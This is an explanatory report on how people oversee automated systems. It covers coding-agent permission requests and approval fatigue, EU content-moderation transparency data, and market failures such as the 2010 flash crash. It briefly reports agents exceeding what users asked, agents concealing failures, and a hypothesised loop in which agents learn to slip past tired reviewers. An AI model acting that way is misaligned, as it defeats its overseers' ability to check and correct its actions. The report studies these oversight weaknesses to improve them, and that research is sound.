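Coding agents, which write and run software, usually ask before they run a command or change a file. The request shows the command, but the user has to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 incident reports, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the actions were approved automatically. Some users turn on automatic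 approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session.

People who leave approval requests on tend to stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

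Like the 95 per cent for VioGén, neither figure proves carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. To measure how many dangerous requests people catch, researchers have to plant some.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 per cent after they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check that can replace permission requests, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

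The check let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six of these. Having the testers review the commands that passed the check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

These results warrant caution because Anthropic was studying its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most customers. Clearly dangerous commands are also well suited to an automated check. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, and Anthropic warned that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

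The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer who recognises the name of her own database has more reason to stop, so 13.6 per cent is probably too low for people guarding their own work, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This suggests that developers miss things in their own projects too. The figures are a poor comparison of the two modes, though, because users choose between them and may choose differently for risky work.

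Each tester saw one planted command. This is closer to real work, where danger is rare, than most of the earlier experiments, in which the machines were wrong far more often. With over a thousand testers, the overall rate is precise to within about two percentage points. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is less reliable because it compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests when the command appeared may have been the fastest clickers. Testing whether individuals get worse as they go would require planting several commands per person.

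An independent experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a much less gloomy result. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions.

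The two rates are not directly comparable. Yan's requests described each action in plain words, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Buying a lounge pass is also less serious than running a destructive command. But the gap suggests that Anthropic's 13.6 per cent is not a fixed limit of human attention. The figure probably owes a lot to long runs of technical requests, nearly all of them harmless.

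Data from ordinary work also show approval rising with experience, but they are harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects over seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the later half. They left 22 per cent fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers did not seem to be getting more lenient in general.

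Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause. However, they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the year, so the code may have improved. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

### Would fewer, larger questions help?

Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of individual permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently push back when a question seems worth their time. Plans are mostly in ordinary language, come up far less often than permission requests, and concern what users want, which they know better than anyone.

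A user may reject a plan because he prefers a different design or because reading it made him think of something to add, so rejections don't show that people catch more danger in plans than in commands. A fair comparison would require planting dangerous steps in both, and Anthropic describes no such test. A plan also doesn't show what goes wrong when the agent carries it out. For example, someone who approves "look up the prices and compare them" can't yet object to a price the agent later invents.

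Yan tested another way of asking fewer questions. Before the day began, a group of 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action.

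The main reason is that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group without rules. Yan's experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps people who have written rules feel that they have already taken care of safety. Those who wrote rules reported feeling as much in control as everyone else. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 chose it.

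Removing harmless requests didn't help either. For another group of 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unwanted actions, no better than people who saw all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, though, so filtering could still help over a long working day.

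Asking users to decide about more than one action at a time seems to help only if their decision is enforced. A user who blocks access to private messages in advance doesn't need to be alert when the agent later tries to read them. An approved plan could work the same way if software stopped the agent whenever it departed from the plan. Otherwise, the user has approved only a statement of intent and still has to watch what the agent does.

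### How developers supervise agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

- Before giving the agent a task, they set limits, for instance by listing things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project.
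- They drafted a plan with the agent and split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately.
- While it ran, they could watch its actions and interrupt, but most of them rarely did.
- Afterwards they reviewed the code, ran tests and sent the agent back to fix mistakes. They talked about this part the most.

Supervisors therefore do much of their work before the agent starts. This is a sensible use of time, because setting a limit that the software enforces takes as long for a ten-step task as for a thousand-step one. Reviewing takes longer as the output grows, and it has to be repeated whenever the agent revises its work, since a fix in one place may change other parts.

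To get through the final review, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output for anything strange. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to catch a mistake. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

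Some of these shortcuts are worse than others. Test results are real evidence because they come from running the code, but they are only as good as the tests, which the agent may have written. Relying on the plan is weaker, because a sensible plan can mislead reviewers, as a sensible process misled the Magentic-UI participants. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That is fair to the developers, but if they can't read everything, an organisation shouldn't count their approval as a full review.

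The study had only seventeen participants, mostly from one company, so it can show that such habits exist but not how common they are. The participants gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, which is probably why watching seemed unnecessary, but Anthropic now promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours.

Larger surveys suggest that the habits are widespread. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write, though about half said they still carefully reviewed most or all of it. But 61 per cent of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action without a close look, only slightly fewer than the 67 per cent among the other developers. Careful code review can't make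 up for this, because an agent that reads a file of passwords or deletes data may leave no sign of it in the finished code.

Knowing about the risks did not make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use does not seem to explain it. Only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Unless their tools keep records automatically, the rest would find it hard to reconstruct an incident.

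In *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Almost half said they read them carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are. One interviewee said approvals defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Reading selectively is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of requests, as long as people can recognise a dangerous one from its text.

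With experience, some users move from approving actions to interrupting them. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run on full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, while users with 750 sessions do so over 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

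Resilient Cyber considers this a deliberate change of strategy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading, emphasising that the rise in interventions is small. Users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that never stops to ask. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it doesn't help against a single destructive command, which can finish before anyone has read it.

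### Do agents wear away their overseers' skills?

Approval fatigue may pass with rest, but Mitchell and colleagues worry about a more lasting loss of skill, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's steps, a person needs the skills to do the job, and people keep those skills by doing it. Once an agent does the job, experienced staff get less practice and newcomers may never learn. The cases that still need a person are the rare and difficult ones, where lack of practice does the most harm. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

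They add that the damage could feed back into the agents through training. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by whether users seem satisfied. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would give later overseers even less reason to look closely.

The paper argues a position and has no new data of its own. Its general mechanism has decades of research on automation behind it. For AI, it cites studies that link extended use to weaker critical thinking, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. It also cites developers' complaints that they struggle to stay engaged, and the shortcuts from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. (Samir Passi is an author of both papers.)

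This evidence does not directly measure whether people who oversee agents get worse at overseeing them. Writing an essay with AI is a different activity from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is very different from the ability to spot a bad command. A developer who skims may be saving effort, and might read as well as ever if she had a reason to. Salerno and colleagues mention a more relevant study, by Balepur and colleagues, in which students with coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the code less well. Understanding the code is part of overseeing it, but students who never learned a skill have not lost it, so this study supports the worry about newcomers more than the worry about experts.

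A direct test would follow the same overseers for about a year, plant errors in their work at intervals, and give a comparable group regular practice without AI. If the overseers caught fewer errors over time but recovered after a holiday, the cause would be fatigue. If only the group with regular practice kept its detection rate, that would be good evidence of skill loss.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference from search engines shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to. Experienced Claude Code users, who interrupt more often, may already be adapting.

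The feedback loop, in which an agent learns from tired reviewers how to get past them, is more speculative. Users do prefer models that agree with them, and researchers have caught agents concealing failures, so the conditions for it exist. But Mitchell and colleagues give no example of an agent that learned this way.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks would mainly reduce fatigue, while regular work without AI would help to preserve skill. Employers could also track whether reviewers spend less time per request while approving just as many, or plant known errors, as is done in X-ray screening. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a company could misuse to judge its staff.

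None of the studies of agents discussed here tested these remedies on people who approve actions all day. They might help each overseer catch more of the errors in the requests she reads, but they would not give her time to read more requests, and breaks and practice would slightly reduce the number she could read.

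## The EU database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets platforms restrict a user's post without anyone approving the restriction first. They must give a reason for every restriction and send a copy of the reason to a public database, where outsiders can look for problems afterwards.

The DSA began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023 and to other online platforms in February 2024. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission enforces the law against platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month, and national authorities deal with the rest. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services it supervises.

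### From a removed photo to a public record

Suppose software at a photo-sharing site mistakes a holiday picture for pornography and removes it. Article 17 of the DSA requires the site to send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. Article 24(5) requires it to submit the statement to the Commission's database "without undue delay" and without personal data. The site's software normally submits it automatically. The public entry contains neither the photo nor a link to it, so readers can see that the site removed an image but can't check whether it was pornographic.

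Most of the entry consists of choices from fixed lists. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) compared the fields with Article 17 and found that they largely matched, with one notable exception.

| Article 17 requires | Fields in the database |
|---|---|
| The restriction, its area and its duration | Type of restriction (on visibility, payments, service or account), countries, start and end dates |
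| The facts behind the decision | Free text, and whether a complaint or the platform's own checks prompted it |
| Any use of automation | Detection: automated or not. Decision: fully, partly or not automated |
| The law or contract term, and why the content breaks it | Ground (illegal or against the platform's terms), category, keywords, free text |
| How to contest the decision | None |

The user should still find out from her own copy how to appeal, but the public can't check whether she did. The form also left platforms a lot of choice. In the January 2024 version, only eight of the 33 fields about the decision were always compulsory, and only one of those eight, for the facts, was a free-text field.

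### 245 statements a second

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms in the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. The platforms marked 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. Reading every statement for one minute would take 44,000 people working eight hours every day, and would not show them the restricted posts.

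Many of these decisions are minor. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping submitted more than half of the 131 million statements in a ten-day sample from November 2023. The service's most common objection was to promotional text laid over a product picture. The mix may have changed since, but two of the three violations that platforms now report most often still concern products and consumer information.

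Platforms can produce reasons at this rate because software fills in the forms, but many of the reasons are generic. For the compulsory account of the facts, Google Shopping used one standard text in 99.5 per cent of its statements. TikTok did the same in 98.5 per cent, and its text said only that it had investigated on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram each used two standard sentences, one for content and one for accounts. AliExpress was the exception in giving specific explanations, such as that a seller had selected the wrong brand name for a product, though it mostly wrote in Chinese.

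Kaushal and colleagues doubt that such standard texts are clear and specific enough to satisfy Article 17. Like the Berlin bank's customer, a user who is told only that her picture broke the site's terms has little on which to base an appeal.

### What the audits found

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined all 353 million statements that eight social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023. The networks were Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the later audits cover the same eight.

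Except for X, the networks almost always cited their own terms rather than the law as the ground for their decisions. Five of them most often chose the category "scope of platform service", which covers nudity, age limits, language requirements and forbidden goods, among other things. Keywords could have narrowed this down, but half the networks used none. YouTube added a keyword to 83 per cent of its statements, but it was always "other". The Commission was partly to blame for the vagueness, because platforms could report that they had suspended or closed an account, but the list of content types had no entry for accounts. Facebook and Instagram therefore chose "other" for more than half their statements and added "account" by hand.

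X's entries were hard to believe. It submitted 466,400 statements in the 100 days. The DSA also requires platforms to publish periodic transparency reports with overall totals, and X's report listed about 2.05 million actions in 54 days, a period that partly overlapped with the 100 days. According to that report, software carried out 74 per cent of the actions against accounts, yet X's database entries attributed every decision to people. X also reported that it always acted on the day the content appeared, and it filed 99.8 per cent of its statements under "synthetic media", a category for material such as AI-generated images.

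Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from the database's first four months. Most of these were also among the 353 million, so the study is not independent confirmation, but it examined whether platforms treat countries differently. The platforms applied 99 per cent of their restrictions throughout the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area.

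Researchers cannot tell from the database whether the eight networks treat languages differently, because none of them filled in the optional language field. This gap is serious because moderation software tends to do worse in languages with little training material. If it wrongly removed more posts in Slovak, for example, no single user would notice, but the pattern should be visible across hundreds of millions of records if they included the language.

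The early problems continued into the second year. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Some platforms had described special measures for the elections, but the moderation they reported did not change significantly. The records could not show whether the platforms did little or the categories were too coarse to capture what they did.

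In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the transparency reports and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 against the new reports. The table gives the number of restrictions, in millions, that each platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and its two columns should match.

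| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | 0 | 20.87 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |

The database has about 169 million fewer of these restrictions than the reports, a shortfall of roughly a fifth. X's figure is zero because it submits statements only about illegal content, although Article 17 also covers breaches of a platform's terms. The figures for restrictions prompted by outside complaints were no more consistent. In the database, Snapchat attributed 1.76 million restrictions to users' notices of illegal content, but its report gave only 2,961.

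Some statements also arrived very late. On the median day, X's new entries were on average 30.9 days old and TikTok's 17.6 days. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. Volume does not explain the delays, since X submitted only about 220,000 statements in six months, while Pinterest submitted 169 million and kept its delays short apart from a 16-day gap in October. In late 2023, X had usually reported on the same day. A month's delay hardly matters for historical research, but it means that nobody can use the database to notice a faulty filter while it is still removing posts.

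Facebook and Instagram still marked none of their decisions as fully automated, despite describing extensive automated moderation in their reports. Pinterest marked 99 per cent of its decisions as partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. The Commission's figure of 43 per cent for fully automated decisions is therefore probably too low. If these three platforms submitted as many statements in the 180 days to September 2026 as they did in late 2025, and all the decisions covered were fully automated, the figure would be about 54 per cent.

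### What a single statement preserves

Comparing totals doesn't show whether one statement would be of any use to a person checking one decision. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, drew up ten questions that such a person should be able to answer from the record. The database's form has room for full answers to four of them: what the decision relied on, who made it, under which rule, and what restriction followed. It allows partial answers on what the platform was alleging and on what the restriction does not imply. The remaining four questions have no field:

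- why the matter was open to doubt
- what must stay true for the restriction to hold
- whether anyone could work through the decision again and reach the same result
- how to challenge it

Brandes then took one real statement from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. In the most informative statement, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it did not use. Another platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. A third admitted that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work. Several of the audits recommend making more fields compulsory, which would produce more entries but would not necessarily make the statements more informative.

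The test covered only 25 statements, 23 of them from a single day. A language model coded them and Brandes checked the coding. The test also gave small and giant platforms equal weight, though weighting them by volume might well have made the result worse, given the standard texts that Google Shopping and TikTok used in 2023. A fairer objection is that Brandes did not examine the statements users receive, which may contain more detail than the public copies.

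A complete statement can still be false. Brandes wrote a deliberately false record of a different kind of decision, and it passed every automatic check. Detecting the falsehood would have required a record from a source other than the decision-maker. Readers of the database have the same problem, because the platform writes each entry and the database does not include the post.

### Has the database failed?

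Critics make a good case that the database misses its aims. Kaushal and colleagues argue that it lets outsiders study moderation only as far as the platforms allow, and that a platform can use it to display compliance while explaining very little. Tessa and colleagues conclude that stronger enforcement and better access to data are needed. The Commission advertises "almost real-time" tracking, which is true of LinkedIn and Snapchat but not of X or TikTok.

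Papaevangelou and Votta accept many of these criticisms but still consider the database a turning point, because it makes moderation observable in a way that was "unattainable before". Earlier transparency reports gave totals for six months or more, and platforms differed in what they counted. Researchers can now download individual decisions from hundreds of companies and compare them. They have learned from this data that shopping sites account for a large share of all moderation, and that LinkedIn's restrictions drop at weekends, which fits its claim that people make most of its decisions.

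The database also made it possible to identify its own worst entries. X's contradictions were visible only because X had published more than one set of figures. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over content moderation, and Papaevangelou and Votta suggest that it could use the contradictions in those proceedings.

This defence is convincing but limited, because the method works only when a company is inconsistent. If X generated both sets of figures from the same faulty file, they would match and the audits would miss the error. In their 2026 audit, Trujillo and colleagues propose that software should check every transparency report against the template before publication. This would take little effort at any volume and would catch wrong language codes and missing tables, but not a false claim that a person made the decision.

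### Appeals and the missing error rate

When a user appeals, someone looks at the actual post. Users first complain to the platform itself. By February 2026 they had contested 165 million decisions this way, and platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on, or 39 per cent.

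A user who loses can turn to an independent out-of-court body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven of these bodies, all currently free for users. Platforms pay the costs even when they win, but they do not have to follow the decisions. In the first half of 2025 the bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. At the 2026 rate, platforms submit 1,800 statements to the database in about seven seconds. The bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

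It would be wrong to conclude that platforms get half their decisions wrong, because users choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose a platform restricts a million posts, users take 100 of these cases to an out-of-court body, and the body judges every case correctly. The same overturn rate is compatible with very different platforms:

| | Careful platform | Careless platform |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 (1%) | 300,000 (30%) |
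| Wrong decisions that users dispute | 52 | 52 |
| Right decisions that users dispute | 48 | 48 |
| Share of disputes overturned | 52% | 52% |

On the careful platform, a user with a genuine grievance is about 107 times as likely to go to the body as a user without one, compared with only 2.5 times on the careless platform. The appeal figures do not include this ratio, and nobody can calculate the error rate from the 52 per cent without it. But if platforms were right to reverse those 17.7 million decisions, they had made at least that many mistakes.

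The overturn rate also depends on factors unrelated to moderation, such as whether users pay a fee. A fee would deter people with weak cases, so the bodies would probably uphold more of the remaining complaints. The Commission's original draft included a fee that the platform would refund if the user won. The final law made the fee optional, and competition between the bodies has since driven it to zero. Hungary's body dropped its charge of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from experience with an industry working group, think free disputes encourage quantity over quality.

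Different bodies also get different results. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its first roughly 1,500 cases. Its mix of cases and the information it receives may differ from those of other bodies. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (2026) found the system operational, but with problems over which decisions qualify, how platforms share case information and whether they carry out the results. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, also name information-sharing as a limit on what the bodies can do. A body that sided with the user whenever a platform failed to send the post would overturn many correct decisions.

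The database also omits errors in which a platform leaves up content that breaks its rules. A platform that leaves a scam online has restricted nothing, so it has no statement of reasons to submit. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports on disputes in which people had flagged a suspected scam and the platform had left it up. Appeals Centre Europe found that the content broke the platform's rules in 86 per cent of them. These are disputed cases too, so the figure is weak evidence of how platforms handle scam reports in general.

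The platforms also publish error figures, which are easy to misread. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported that its software for users' content was 98.9 per cent accurate but caught only 0.15 per cent of rule-breaking content. These figures can both be true because most videos and comments are harmless, so software that flags almost nothing is right about nearly all of them. Facebook reported that 96 per cent of what its software flagged broke the rules. This figure is not directly comparable with the 52 per cent of disputes that platforms lost, because the two describe different sets of posts and Facebook assessed its own software.

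An independent estimate of the error rate would require a random sample of restrictions, with the original posts. If the true rate were around 5 per cent, reviewers could measure it to within one percentage point by examining about 1,800 decisions, roughly as many as the out-of-court bodies handled in half a year. The database could supply most of the list to sample from, but it lacks tens of millions of decisions by X and YouTube, and its entries can't be used to find the original posts. Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have faced substantial barriers in using it.

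## Case reports from fast automated systems

Long before AI agents existed, programs in financial markets exchanged messages faster than people could follow. Exchanges responded with automatic trading halts, and regulators made firms keep detailed records. Both measures have been tested in real failures, so they are a useful comparison for newer systems.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US flash crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades on a single electronic market run by CME Group in Chicago. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote their joint report at length in *The Flash Crash*. A draft paper with the same main title, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash*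 (2016), supplies some of the price details.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| From 2:32 | Fast-trading firms and other buyers absorb the sales at first. Some buy futures and sell shares, which passes the pressure to the stock market |
| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply. The E-mini loses nearly 5 per cent in about three and a half minutes |
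| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. CME's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then recovers |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Accenture's shares fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The fund company used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other traders became more active. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts.

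The pause came from a CME safeguard called stop logic. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and trigger another sale. CME's software halted the E-mini if such a cascade would have moved the price by more than six index points, or a little over half a per cent. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

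A person can read about 20 words in five seconds, so nobody worked out what was wrong during the pause. The software only had to detect that the price was about to move too far, which didn't require anyone to know the cause.

But it protected only one market. Accenture's shares collapsed after the E-mini had already resumed trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and their programs made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels.

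### Five months to reconstruct it, and years of argument

Regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash of 6 May 2010, according to the *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro* (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010). The final report is dated 30 September on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, 147 days after a fall that had lasted under five minutes.

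The report emphasised the fund company's sale, and CME objected the next day. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The seller made more than half of its sales while the market was rising again. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but these figures fit the regulators' own.

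They don't settle the matter, because much of the volume came from firms that buy and resell almost immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Somebody else had to buy the rest of what was being sold, and few people wanted to. They also found that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Aldrich and colleagues also support the official account, using a simulation in which a large sale in a nervous market is enough to cause a crash. Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*. They present suggestive evidence that trading between the futures and stock markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in Chicago.

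In April 2015, almost five years after the 2010 flash crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. According to Fortune (2016), his program had placed about $200 million of sell orders and changed them thousands of times. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and the CFTC found that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the market. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. His guilty plea doesn't settle whether he caused it, since a person can spoof a market without crashing it. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash'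 gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Even the effect of the pause is in doubt. CME credits it with the recovery, but Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some share trades were increasingly delayed during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation tentative and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the correction.

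Aldrich and colleagues had order data to the millisecond, but they did not have the design of the programs that placed the orders. They also could not rerun the afternoon without the fund's sale or without Sarao. They could therefore use the log to establish the sequence of events well, but only some of the causes.

### Price limits and their costs

Exchanges and regulators extended automatic stops after the crash. American stock exchanges now halt all trading, usually for 15 minutes, if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close. A 20 per cent fall halts trading for the rest of the day. Separate limits on individual shares trigger five-minute pauses. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its futures trading system rejects any offer to sell below the current price limit, though trading can continue above it.

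These stops have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015 the E-mini fell by its 5 per cent limit, and CME paused it from 9:25 until 9:30, according to the SEC research reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The pause removed the main guide to share prices in the last five minutes before the stock market opened. Exchanges then halted individual securities more than a thousand times that day, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares they held were not trading. A stop is most useful when waiting does little harm, but in a market it can deprive other people of a price they need.

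Price limits also act late for a firm whose program has gone wrong. In November 2010 the SEC therefore adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. These checks must block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over $460 million because of a software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

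In late July 2012, a technician installing new trading software missed one of Knight Capital's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares bought or sold, but had not retested the rest of the program. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

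On 1 August, Knight's staff began receiving automated emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" at about 8:01 a.m. By the time the market opened at 9:30, the system had sent 97, roughly one a minute. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. The SEC considers them a missed opportunity. That is fair, but the important emails are easier to pick out in hindsight, and how noticeable they were depends on how much other automated mail the same people received.

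After the opening, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders Knight had already filled. Senior staff soon saw large holdings building up in an account that normally held unmatched trades. But their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or where the holdings came from, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While the orders continued, engineers looking for the fault suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

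In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At that morning's average pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the orders after about one second, even if no one knew about the eighth server. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

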